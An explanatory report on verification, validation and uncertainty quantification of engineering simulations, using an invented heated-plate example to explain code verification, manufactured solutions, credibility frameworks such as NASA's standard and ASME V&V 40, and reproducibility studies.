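# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of computer simulations used for policy and engineering decisions

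## What verification, validation and uncertainty quantification are

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification are the main checks that engineers and scientists make on a computer simulation before relying on it. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation means determining how well those equations represent the real world for a particular use, by comparing results with measurements not used to build the model. Uncertainty quantification means identifying what is uncertain in a simulation and working out how uncertain the result is. In this report, a model is a set of equations or rules, a code is the program that solves them, and a simulation is one run of the code.

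Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification matter because people act on simulations of things they cannot test in full. Some can never be tested physically, such as the catastrophic failure of a full-size nuclear containment building or a nuclear weapon in a transport accident (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003, *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*). Coveney and Highfield (2021), in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, add government policy on pandemics and climate, the creation of new materials, and the design of the first commercial fusion reactor. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, cite *Ohio v. EPA*, in which a US federal appeals court held the government liable because it had used a computer model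 to set emission limits for power plants without trying to find out how reliable the model was.

### A heated plate

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A metal plate receives heat at a rate of q watts per square metre and loses it to the surrounding air. The heat-transfer coefficient, h, measures how readily the air carries heat away: it is the number of watts that each square metre sheds for every degree by which the plate is hotter than the air. Once the temperature settles, heat in equals heat out, so the temperature rise is

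ΔT = q / h

Engineers have tested the plate at q = 8,000 W/m² with h = 100 W/m²K, and its temperature rose 80 K. It must run at 12,000 W/m² without rising more than 130 K. The rise at 12,000 W/m² is the quantity of interest, meaning the output the decision depends on, and nobody has measured it. The model gives 12,000/100 = 120 K, so the plate seems to pass with 10 K to spare. But if h were 92 instead of 100, the rise would be just over 130 K and the plate would fail.

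### From reality to a decision

Getting from a real object to a decision about it takes several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of error. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) follows these steps through a harder problem than the plate, in which an aluminium rod hits a thick aluminium target at high speed, much as a projectile hits armour.

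The analyst first builds a conceptual model by deciding which parts of reality to include. For the rod, the analyst assumes that the impact is violent enough to make the metal flow like a fluid, and therefore ignores the metal's strength. For the heated plate, the analyst assumes that all the heat leaves through the air and none by radiation or through the bolts. If that assumption is wrong, care in the later steps will not correct the error.

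The analyst then chooses the equations, which for the rod start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Those laws are not in serious doubt, but the analyst also needs formulas for how aluminium behaves under enormous pressure, and these are approximations. The committee points out that such approximations usually hold over a much narrower range than the governing equations, and that the one with the narrowest range limits where the whole result holds. The equations also need inputs, such as material properties and the starting state, and some of these will be inaccurate.

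A programmer then turns the equations into code. Computers are finite, so derivatives become differences between neighbouring points on a grid, and integrals become sums. The chosen method may have a weakness that shows up only on certain problems. Code bugs are also "the rule, not the exception", the committee writes, and a single one can make the output of an otherwise excellent model worthless.

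To run the code, the analyst chooses a grid and a time step, and the computer rounds its numbers. A coarse grid gives a different answer from a fine one. In the committee's run, the rod had gone about 0.7 cm into the target when the simulation ended. Whether that figure is good enough depends on all the earlier steps and on how accurately the user needs to know the depth, which the committee supposes is to within a couple of millimetres.

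Last, somebody interprets the result and uses it to make a decision. *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats interpretation as a separate phase of simulation with its own sources of error. The National Research Council notes that a model can predict one quantity of interest very well and another badly in the same problem. A rod simulation, for example, might get the depth right and the fine ripples on the surface wrong. So it is easy to make the mistake of trusting one output because the model predicted another well.

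### What the terms cover

Verification covers the middle of this chain, from the equations to the run. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it as determining how far a model complies with the requirements and specifications in its conceptual and mathematical models. It does not involve comparing the model with the real world. Verification consists of code verification, which tests the program for mistakes on problems with known answers, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular run. The US Department of Defense's 1994 definitions left it unclear whether verification included the accuracy of the numerical solution, so the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics amended the wording to include it.

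Validation compares a simulation's results with reality. NASA defines it as the process of determining the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Coveney and Highfield repeat a slogan that distinguishes verification, "solving the equations right", from validation, "solving the right equations".

Calibration, or tuning, means adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with data, and it is not validation. Suppose the engineers in the plate example got h = 100 by dividing 8,000 by the 80 K they measured. The formula would then reproduce that test perfectly even if its physics were wrong, so only another test, with h held at 100, could provide evidence against it. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, most researchers in structural dynamics, the study of how structures vibrate, have used "model validation" to mean the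 tuning of poorly understood joints and connectors.

Of the three terms, uncertainty quantification varies most in usage. NASA's standard has no entry for it, and its nearest term is "uncertainty characterization", which means identifying and describing all the relevant sources of uncertainty. NASA staff put the matter more plainly in training slides: "So how wrong might our models be?" The National Research Council's definition also includes working out how all the errors and uncertainties affect the predicted quantity of interest. *Reliability and reproducibility in computational science* (Coveney, Groen and Hoekstra, 2021) defines the term by the sources of error and names only two: systematic errors from estimating parameters, and random errors from the random number generators in the code.

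Under the two-source definition, a study of the plate would account for uncertainty in h but miss the heat that the plate radiates, because leaving out radiation is neither a parameter error nor a random one. The National Research Council found that common practice concentrated on uncertain inputs and gave much less attention to other sources of uncertainty. Anyone who reads that a team has "quantified the uncertainty" in a simulation should therefore find out which uncertainties the team included.

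### Kinds of uncertainty

Specialists sort uncertainty in two ways, by its nature and by its place in the simulation.

Uncertainty can be classified by its nature as aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is inherent variation in the system, which more knowledge does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, illustrate the difference with a factory that makes parts nominally 0.5 metres long. The lengths of the parts vary slightly, and this variation is aleatory. An engineer who measures thousands of parts can describe the variation precisely, but can reduce it only by changing the manufacturing process. An engineer who has measured only three parts also has epistemic uncertainty about how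 much the lengths vary, which more measurements can reduce.

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic also depends on the question. The length of any part from this factory is described by a probability distribution, so the uncertainty is aleatory, but the length of the part on the bench is a single number, unknown until it is measured, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Similarly, if draughts in the room make h vary from hour to hour for the plate, that variation is aleatory, while ignorance of its average value is epistemic.

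Roy and Oberkampf represent aleatory uncertainty with a probability distribution and epistemic uncertainty with an interval, without claiming that any value in the interval is more likely than another. Bayesian statisticians use probability distributions for epistemic uncertainty too, interpreting them as degrees of belief. Usage of the terms also varies. Coveney and Highfield use "epistemic" for systematic errors, such as those from differences between measuring instruments, and "aleatoric" for random effects.

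Uncertainty can be classified by whether it lies in the parameters, the structure or the scenario. For the plate, the uncertain parameter is h. The structure is the formula itself, which may be wrong even with the best possible h. Specialists call the remaining gap between prediction and reality model discrepancy. The scenario is the set of conditions the analyst assumes, here a heat flux of 12,000 W/m², clean air and no boxes stacked against the hot face. Roy and Oberkampf warn that scenario assumptions, including those about damage and misuse, are among the hardest uncertainties to identify. In policy work, a scenario is often a choice rather than an unknown fact. For example, future carbon emissions depend on what governments do, so a climate modeller can report the effects of a given emissions path without assigning it a probability.

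Numerical error is another source of uncertainty. When removing it is impractical, Roy and Oberkampf convert it into an epistemic uncertainty. They reject treating it as random because, they argue, it shifts every result in the same direction, like a badly zeroed scale.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, noted that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues (1994) made the best-known argument that validation is impossible, drawing mainly on models of groundwater and rock chemistry.

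They argue that a statement can be shown to be true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the outcome. For example, someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but they go out because their mother has died. The statement was honest but incomplete. Logic and mathematics are closed systems, so a programmer can verify an algorithm, but an aquifer is an open system. Nobody knows the properties of the rock everywhere, and drilling enough holes to find out could change how water flows through it. Modellers measure small samples, using methods that themselves rest on assumptions, and then assign values to blocks that may be kilometres across.

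A model that agrees with data can still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors inside a model can cancel. Suppose that in a rival model of the plate, h is 100 at the test temperature but drops to 90 when the plate gets hotter. This model also gives 80 K at 8,000 W/m², so the test cannot show which model is right. But at 12,000 W/m² the rival model gives 133 K, which is over the limit, while the first model stays under it. Concluding that the first model is true because it predicted the measured 80 K would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

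Oreskes and colleagues would replace "validated" with "confirmed", and they treat confirmation as a matter of degree. More matching observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that a model is sound, but never certain. They sharply criticise hydrologists' habit of splitting a record in two, tuning the model on the first half and calling the comparison with the second half "verification". The comparison typically goes badly and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second half becomes calibration data too. They also draw on follow-up studies that compared groundwater predictions with what later happened. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. The sample is small and the models date from before the mid-1990s, but these studies test predictive accuracy directly. The failures had ordinary causes, such as a wrong picture of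 the system or a tuning record too short to show the range of natural conditions.

Validation is usually defended as a test of whether a model is good enough for a stated use, not as proof that the model is true. NASA's definition therefore refers to degree and to intended uses. The National Research Council likewise holds that verification and validation are not yes/no questions, and that a validation assessment is well defined only for stated quantities of interest and a stated accuracy. For example, the plate formula is false because it ignores the radiation that every warm object emits, but if its predictions are within 5 K at 12,000 W/m², it is good enough for a decision with a 10 K margin. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) proposes a procedure in which each experiment raises or lowers trust in the model, depending on how well the model did and how much that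 experiment matters. The paper offers this as a way past the "paralyzing" objection that models can only ever be invalidated.

Against the demand for truth, the reply succeeds. In fact it is hard to tell this step-by-step trust from what Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation. What remains there is a quarrel over a word, though not an idle one, because a member of the public who hears "validated" may well take it to mean "true". Nor is there much dispute about the mathematical half of the work: Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that verification can reach a high degree of confidence and that validation is the bottleneck. (Oreskes and colleagues would still call a comparison with known solutions "benchmarking", since the whole point of a code is to go where no known solution exists.)

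The reply is much weaker for predictions outside the tested conditions. Stating the plate's intended use makes clear that it will operate at 12,000 W/m² but was tested at 8,000, but this does not rule out the rival model with h = 90. The National Research Council accepts this limit, saying that a validation assessment gives direct information about accuracy only within the range of conditions observed. NASA calls that range the domain of validation. For the plate, another afternoon of laboratory testing would solve the problem. No such test is possible for a nuclear waste store, where Oreskes and colleagues think geological change is almost certain given enough time.

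Researchers working on waste repositories had argued that testing a model in conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes money and can lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues replied that success in varied conditions supports the ideas built into a model, and that failure shows where they stop working. The first argument holds when the use falls inside the tested range, where extra conditions add little. When the use falls outside that range, the second argument holds, because the main reason to trust the model is that it has the physics right. For example, a test at 4,000 W/m², where the plate will never run, could reveal that h changes with temperature.

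Oreskes and colleagues also anticipated the "good enough" reply and addressed it in their notes. The repository researchers had said that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal rules. That argument only moves the question to whether the rules are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had proposed validating a model for a particular site and range, and had allowed that if the data were too uncertain for the model to meet its performance criterion, one would have to change the criterion to something more plausible. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is plausible and acceptable. The definition of validation does not answer that. If people can loosen the criterion until the model passes, the criterion tests nothing, so they have to set the intended use and required accuracy before they see how the model performs.

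## Deciding what the simulation is for and how good it must be

Nobody can say whether a simulation is good enough until they know which decision it will inform. The formula for the heated plate may be accurate enough to decide whether the plate can run at 12,000 W/m², but an engineer can't use it to work out how long the plate takes to warm up, because it doesn't include time. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an engineering model's validity covers particular inputs, parameters and outputs, which in effect limits the model to the application it was validated for. So the work begins with the decision, and most of what this section describes should happen before anyone runs the code.

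### The question, the context of use and the quantity of interest

V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018, provides a useful vocabulary. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) goes through the standard step by step. The analyst first writes down the question of interest, which is the question the decision-maker needs answered. The analyst then defines the context of use, which is the exact part the model will play in answering that question and the other evidence that people will weigh with it.

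The question is whether the plate can run at 12,000 W/m² without its temperature rising more than 130 K. In one possible context of use, the formula, with h taken from the test at 8,000 W/m², predicts the steady temperature rise at 12,000 W/m², and nobody tests the plate at that load before it enters service. In another, the formula picks the most promising of three plates, and the laboratory then tests that plate at 12,000 W/m². The equation is the same in both, but in the second the laboratory test will probably reveal a mistake.

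NASA requires a similar record of a model's intended use, including the decision it will inform and the range over which its developers expect to validate it. When they finish the model, they also list its permissible uses, and anyone who later proposes a new use must check it against that list.

The quantity of interest is obvious for the plate, but choosing one can take judgement. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, studied an imagined accident at a US reactor in which a main coolant pipe breaks clean through. They considered four possible safety criteria for roughly the first two seconds. The least restrictive was that the fuel should keep a shape that water can still cool, but they doubted that there would be enough experimental data to test a simulation of it. The most restrictive was that water should not begin to boil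 at the fuel surface. There were enough data to test this, but the limit was stricter than safety required. They chose the point at which significant steam voids appear in the water, partly because they could check a simulation of it, though they accepted that this too might prove stricter than necessary.

### Setting the accuracy

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the decision. For the plate, the engineers have to agree how much of the 10 K reserve the formula's error may use up, say 5 K. A generic tolerance could be too loose. For example, ten per cent of 120 K is 12 K, which is more than the whole reserve.

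They should settle the figure before they see any comparison. NASA requires projects to record acceptance criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity, and a designated technical authority outside the modelling team must approve them. This at least partly answers Oreskes and colleagues' question about who decides what is acceptable.

Viceconti and colleagues argue for sufficient rigour rather than the greatest possible accuracy, because a more complex model usually needs more parameters, some of them poorly known, and can hide basic errors.

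### Ranking the phenomena

Next, the analyst has to decide which physics the simulation must get right. Nuclear engineers usually do this with a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), in which experts list every process that could plausibly matter and rank each by its effect on the quantity of interest.

Hanson and colleagues had three panels separately score each process from 1 to 9. Only about 27% of the processes ended with a score of 5 or more, so later work could concentrate on those. The panels sometimes disagreed. They gave flashing, the sudden boiling of water when its pressure drops, scores of 8, 9 and 3. The panel that gave the 3 had thought flashing unlikely so early in the accident, but it accepted a final score of 9 pending confirmation. Another panel gave the pressure distribution in the chamber above the fuel a 9, while the others gave it 5 and 6. That panel then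 concluded that trouble with a computer code on a different task had swayed its judgement, and the final score was 6. When discussion did not settle a dispute, the organisers kept the process in the table at its highest score.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, describes a version that also ranks how much is known about each phenomenon. A table of this kind for the plate might look like this:

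| Phenomenon | Effect on the temperature rise | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Air carrying heat away | High | Good at 8,000 W/m² |
| Change in h as the plate gets hotter | High | Poor |
| Radiation from the surface | Medium | Good |
| Heat escaping through the bolts | Low | Fair |

The money is best spent on the item in the second row, because it is both important and poorly understood. It also distinguishes the formula from the rival model in the last section.

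Experts can be wrong about what matters, and there is some disagreement about what the ranking should describe. Hanson and colleagues wanted their panels to ignore how any particular code behaved, so that the table would apply to the reactor whichever code someone later chose. Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, argue that anyone propagating uncertainties through a safety code needs to know which processes dominate inside that code. I think the first approach is right for a table meant to be used with any code, and the second for an uncertainty analysis with a particular one.

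An expert ranking helps people decide what a code should contain. A ranking made with the code shows which inputs are worth varying, but cannot reveal a process the code leaves out.

### How much evidence: the method of V&V 40

V&V 40 requires more evidence as the model risk rises. Its users judge that risk by rating model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Model influence is high if nobody will test the plate at 12,000 W/m² and low if the laboratory will test it anyway. The consequence depends on whether an overheated plate would spoil a batch of paint or injure someone.

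The user then sets a goal for each credibility factor, such as the checks on the code, the number of samples tested and the closeness of the tests to the intended use. The standard has 13 factors, or 23 counting sub-factors, each with two to four ranked levels. For the number of test samples, for example, level b means several samples but too few for statistics. ASME says the standard is for working out how much verification and validation a model needs, since other documents already cover how to do it. The method leaves a lot to judgement. In *Credibility is Everything*, Baloyi (2022) reports the engineer Linda Knudsen's warning that the framework will not specify the rigour a model needs and is not for beginners.

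Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, set different accuracy requirements for the same model depending on its use. They simulated a bending test on a titanium plate that surgeons use to fix broken ribs. In the first context of use, the simulation would be the only evidence that adding screw holes does not weaken the plate. They rated its influence on the decision high and the consequence of a wrong decision medium, and required errors below 5%, with uncertainties included in the validation comparison. In the second, the simulation would only supplement physical tests of pre-bent plates, so they rated its influence medium and accepted a 10% error.

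### The tibial tray

ASME's technical report VVUQ 40.1 (2026) is a worked example that applies the framework to a tibial tray, the metal part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and each has to survive repeated loading without cracking. Fatigue-testing every size is slow and expensive, so the manufacturer would rather find the size most likely to fail and test that one.

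NAFEMS's *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2020), a conference presentation of the same example, sets out the steps. The question is whether a new tray design resists fatigue. The context of use is narrower, because the model simulates the standard laboratory fatigue test and predicts only the quantity of interest, which is the peak stress in each size. The manufacturer uses those stresses to choose the worst-case size or sizes for physical testing. The analysts combine model influence with decision consequence to assess risk, use that risk to choose the rigour for each of the 13 factors, carry out the checks, and then judge whether the model is credible enough for this use.

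The decision relies less on the model because a tray must still survive the physical test. But the test offers no protection if the model picks the wrong size, because a strong tray would pass and a weaker one could reach patients untested. The model therefore has to rank the sizes correctly, which it can do even if every stress it predicts is somewhat wrong.

How much error is tolerable then depends on how close the sizes are in peak stress. ASTM's (2019) standard practice for simulating these trays reports one laboratory's comparison with strain gauges, in which the calculated stress was 6.8% too low at one spot on the tray and 3.1% too high at another. ASTM advises users to consider this difference when they choose the worst case. As an invented example, suppose the model gives peak stresses of 300 MPa for one size and 280 MPa for another, at different spots. If the first figure is 3.1%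 too high and the second 6.8% too low, the true stresses are about 291 and 300 MPa. The second size then has the higher stress, so the manufacturer should test both.

ASTM also notes that the loads in a patient's knee will generally differ from those in the standard practice. Evidence that a model is credible for choosing which tray to test therefore does not establish that it is credible for predicting how long a tray will last in a patient.

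### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA rates the same two things, on five levels each, and colours the combinations:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
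| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Simulations in red boxes are clear candidates for applying NASA's full standard. In yellow boxes, managers and the technical authority decide how much of it to apply, and in green boxes there is no strong reason to apply it.

NASA defines a simulation's influence on a decision by what other evidence exists. Nobody has tested the plate at its working load. If the engineers count the test at 8,000 W/m² as ample data from a similar system in a similar environment, the influence is "significant". If they do not, and have no other model, it is "controlling". When the worst outcome is a minor injury, which NASA classes as a moderate consequence, this judgement about the test determines whether the matrix rates the plate yellow (significant) or red (controlling).

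According to Baloyi, Knudsen contrasted V&V 40 with the 2008 version of NASA's standard, which prescribed a level for each activity at each level of risk. NASA's 2024 edition narrowed the difference by having projects record their own thresholds and letting them adjust the matrix.

### Judging a model by the decision it leads to

If the decision is what matters, closeness of outputs may be the wrong test of a simulation. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (Biglari and Denil, 2025) proposes that a simplified model is valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a better model that takes more computation. In its example, a car on a three-lane highway must decide whether to change lanes. The better model gives every surrounding car its own controller, while the simplified one assumes that each car keeps a constant acceleration. The models count as agreeing if they lead to the same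 lane decision, even if they predict different paths. The method finds where agreement ends by repeatedly halving a range of distances to a neighbouring car, then does the same for speeds and accelerations.

The plate example shows the appeal of this approach, which saves effort where more precision would not change the decision. We treat the rival model, with h = 90 at high temperature, as the better one. The plate passes at loads up to 13,000 W/m² under the simple formula and up to 11,700 W/m² under the rival, so the two disagree only between those loads. At 15,000 W/m² they predict temperature rises of 150 K and 167 K, a large gap, but the plate fails under both, so the simple formula is good enough.

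The technique can mislead in several ways. The region where the two models agree depends on the decision rule, and raising the limit from 130 K to 150 K moves the disagreement to loads between 13,500 and 15,000 W/m². A yes-or-no comparison also hides how close a case is to the limit, since rises of 60 K and 129 K both pass. The search for the boundary assumes that the fast model stays valid as neighbouring cars get farther away, and it could miss an isolated pocket of disagreement. The most serious problem is that the reference is another model, so if both models leave out the same thing, they will agree on the wrong decision. Biglari and Denil reduce this risk by using their slower model only in the conditions in which it has been validated, and they acknowledge that they cannot generalise from a single case study. The technique looks useful for deciding when a fast model can replace a validated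 one, but it does not replace measurements.

### How this step goes wrong

Electricity grids offer a current example of vague requirements. Large data centres can switch to backup power when the grid voltage dips, and in July 2026 about 3,800 MW of demand left a US grid this way after a single fault. Grid operators now require models of this response. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents and found two comparisons of a standard model with measured events. Both reported a mismatch, but neither had stated how much error was acceptable, so there was no agreed standard for judging the model. Refitting the model to each event reduced the error, but nobody then tested the refitted model on a new event. None of the operators' procedures it examined requires comparing a model with a measured response and judging the match by a criterion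 set in advance.

Even careful teams can also lower their targets once they have results. Park and Lee planned to reach at least the middle level on three-level credibility factors and the third level on four-level ones. Three of their testing factors fall short, partly because they tested under a single condition, and they explain that they moderated the goals "in proportion to the available evidence". The method is meant to work the other way, with the risk determining how much evidence is needed. They had also set a final criterion, that the error should lie within the combined uncertainty of simulation and test. Two of the five outputs missed it, one by more than a factor of two, but they judged the model acceptable because every error was still below 5%. Tuning helped keep the errors that low. They tried six values for the friction between plate and rollers and kept the one they judged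 closest to the measurements, and only two of the six would have kept all five outputs within 5%. Park and Lee reported all this openly, which many teams would not.

The third mistake is to reuse a model for a new question. Park and Lee tested flat plates with 8 holes and then simulated plates with 10 and 12, which nobody had tested. The predicted change was under 0.2%, and there is good physical reason to believe this because the rollers load the same short stretch of plate whatever its length. Even so, they conclude that physical tests would be needed before the simulation could stand alone as evidence, the first context of use they had set out to support.

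Sometimes the new question looks like the old one on a larger scale. In the July 2026 event, the first data centres to disconnect raised the network voltage, which made others disconnect. A model checked against voltage dips one site at a time cannot reproduce that cascade. More generally, Barbedienne and colleagues describe how every part of an assembled simulation can be credible by itself while the errors allowed in each part add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. An engineer who joins validated models has a new model with a new context of use, and has to start again from the question it is meant to answer.

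## Checking the code and estimating its numerical error

The formula for the heated plate takes one division, which anybody can check by hand, but it treats the whole plate as having a single temperature. If the heater warms some parts more than others, the engineers might write a program that computes the temperature at a grid of points across the plate. Code verification checks this program for mistakes, and solution verification estimates how much error the finite grid causes in the computed temperatures.

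Code verification has to come first because the usual estimates of numerical error assume that the error shrinks in a known way as the grid gets finer, and a bug can break that assumption. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) covers both code verification and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular run. It deals with codes that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or pressure vary in space and time. Code verification usually needs to be done only once for each set of options in the program, at least on smooth problems, but analysts have to repeat solution verification for every run that differs significantly from earlier ones.

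### Ordinary tests

The easiest tests come from general software practice. A unit test runs one small part of the program by itself and compares its output with a known answer. For the plate, the heat-loss routine should return 8,000 W/m² when the surface is 80 K hotter than the air and h is 100. The National Research Council recommends testing these lowest-level pieces first and then larger and larger assemblies, with test problems at every level.

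A regression test reruns the program after each change and compares the output with that of an earlier version. It is good at finding accidental changes, but if a mistake was there from the start, the old and new versions will agree.

A conservation check tests whether quantities that should balance actually do. Once the plate's temperature settles, the heat leaving it must equal the heat entering. If the program loses heat somewhere between grid points, the totals will differ. But the check would not catch a wrong value of h. If the programmer typed 50 instead of 100, the plate would settle at 160 K and the heat would still balance.

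Comparison with an exact solution is more demanding because it tests the answer itself. Few exact solutions exist for complicated equations, and they often involve big simplifications. Roy gives the example of flow between two parallel plates, one of which is sliding. The fluid's speed changes linearly across the gap, so the viscous diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A code could get that term wrong and still match the exact solution. An evenly heated plate has the same drawback. Its temperature is the same at every point, so no heat flows sideways, and a program with the wrong sign on sideways conduction would still give the correct 80 K.

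### Manufactured solutions

The method of manufactured solutions gets round the shortage of exact solutions by choosing the answer first and then working out which problem it solves. The steps are easiest to follow in a case small enough to do on paper. Take the equation for steady heat conduction along a bar whose ends stay at zero temperature:

−u'' = f, with u = 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1

Here u is the temperature at position x, u'' is its second derivative, and f is the heat supplied at each point, in units that make the constants equal to 1. An engineer normally knows f and wants u. The tester instead picks u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends, and differentiates it twice to get u'' = −π² sin(πx), so f = −u'' = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this f and already knows the temperature it should return at every point. No real bar has to be heated in this pattern, because verification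 concerns only the mathematics.

The program works on a grid, so it cannot take the second derivative exactly. A common method replaces u'' with

[u(x − Δx) − 2u(x) + u(x + Δx)] / Δx²

where Δx is the distance between grid points. A Taylor expansion shows that this expression equals u'' + (Δx²/12)u'''' plus much smaller terms. The error is therefore proportional to the square of the spacing, which is why numerical analysts call the method second-order. Halving the spacing must cut the error by a factor of four. For the bar, a correct program gives these results:

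| Grid spacing Δx | Largest error in u | Reduction from the previous grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 4.09 times |
| 1/16 | 0.00322 | 4.02 times |
| 1/32 | 0.00080 | 4.01 times |

The last step is to compare the observed order of accuracy with the order that theory gives. If refining the grid by a factor r reduces the error from E₂ to E₁, the observed order is

p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

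which for the last two rows is 2.00.

Checking that the error shrinks at the expected rate is a much stricter test than looking at its size. Roy ranks the criteria from weakest to strongest: an expert's opinion that the output looks right, a small error against a known solution, an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer, and an error that shrinks at the expected rate. Suppose one end of the bar has a prescribed heat flow instead of a fixed temperature, and the programmer computes the slope there with a crude formula using one neighbouring point. The code passes the third criterion because the error still shrinks with every refinement, but it fails the fourth because the error only halves each time.

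A poorly chosen solution can hide the mistake, though. The crude formula's error is proportional to Δx times the second derivative of u at the end of the bar, and the second derivative of sin(πx) is zero there. The error would therefore still fall by a factor of four with that solution, whereas it would fall by a factor of only about two with u = cos(πx/2), which would reveal the mistake. For this reason, Roy advises testers to choose smooth functions none of whose derivatives vanish, and to keep the terms of the equations similar in size so that no term hides the others.

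Roy illustrates the method by using two air flow codes, Premo and Wind, to solve the equations for frictionless supersonic flow. The manufactured solution combines sines and cosines for density, velocity and pressure. The source term for conservation of mass alone fills several lines, so Roy recommends deriving such terms with algebra software. On five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, the errors of both codes fell at about second order. The observed order settled at 2 for Premo and slightly above 2 for Wind, and Roy wanted a finer grid before drawing a conclusion about the difference. A fuller test would have replaced the regular square grids with the stretched and skewed ones that engineers need for real shapes.

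### Mistakes that the method misses

Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They ran blind tests to find out which mistakes it exposes. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan point out in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that the method of manufactured solutions misses coding errors of the same order as the numerical method being tested.

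Suppose the code for the bar mistakenly uses the average of f at the two neighbouring points instead of f at the point itself. The largest errors on the first three grids become 0.255, 0.064 and 0.016. They are about five times as large as they should be, but each is about a quarter of the one before, so the observed order is still 2 and the code passes. The danger is limited because the answer still converges to the right value, and a grid study of the actual problem will include the extra error in its estimate.

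The method of manufactured solutions has other, larger gaps. It generally won't find mistakes that make a code slow or prone to crashing, because they don't affect the solution. Each option that changes the equations needs its own test. Applying the method to solutions that jump, as they do at shock waves and boundaries between materials, was still an open research problem when Roy wrote. The tester also has to be able to add arbitrary source terms to the program, which is hard without access to its code.

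The method also does not test whether the equations are the right ones. A plate code that leaves out radiation can pass every test described so far. A program can also converge smoothly to the wrong answer for the problem someone wants solved. The section on AI-written solvers covers this danger and the certificates that expose it.

When people cannot run such tests, they often compare two codes with each other. Roy urges caution, because agreement with an unverified code proves little, and new codes often borrow algorithms from older ones and may share their faults. The same caution applies to agreement between materials codes, discussed later.

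### Whether anyone else can rerun the code

All these tests require having the program and being able to run it, which is often not possible with published research. Stodden, Krafczyk and Bhaskar (2018), in *Enabling the Verification of Computational Results*, looked at 306 articles from the *Journal of Computational Physics*, which encourages authors to share code and data. From the articles and by emailing the authors, they obtained code and data for only 55. Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from reproducing computational results*, report that the team spent at most four hours on each of those 55 and reproduced parts of 18 and the complete results of none.

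Coveney and colleagues, introducing the journal issue in which the 2021 paper appeared, wrote that none of the more than three hundred studies examined could be fully reproduced. This is true but may suggest 306 serious attempts. For about four fifths of the articles there was nothing to run. For the rest, four hours is not long to get someone else's research code working, and a failure in that time doesn't mean the result was wrong. The study does show how rarely a reader could check a published simulation in an afternoon, which it attributes mainly to poor documentation, missing information about functions and settings, and missing licences.

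Krafczyk and colleagues then spent up to 40 hours on each of five of the more promising articles, and added two others along the way. They broke each article into separate computational experiments, ran or repaired the original code, and wrote new code where none existed. Another member of the group then reran the result on a different computer. From this work they recommend one master script that regenerates everything in the article, a record of the exact version of all software used, and a saved seed for any random numbers. They accept that output identical to the last digit may be impossible on parallel computers, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

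Having the original code makes results easier to reproduce but does not guarantee the same numbers. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce a statistical analysis (not a simulation) of immigration and policy preferences. Teams given the original code matched 76.9% of the results to the second decimal place, and teams given only a description matched 48.1%. Reproducing a result does not show that the code is correct, since a bug will produce the same wrong answer for everyone. But running the code lets outsiders look for bugs, and this became a public issue when people tried to rerun the CovidSim epidemic code.

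### Round-off and iteration

Even a correct program gives a slightly wrong answer, partly because computers keep a limited number of digits. This part of the error is called round-off. In Roy's example, a computer working in single precision gets 0.9999999 for three times one third. Round-off errors are usually harmless, but they can build up in simulations that step through time, and they matter when a tiny change in the numbers causes a large change in the answer. The usual remedy is to carry more digits.

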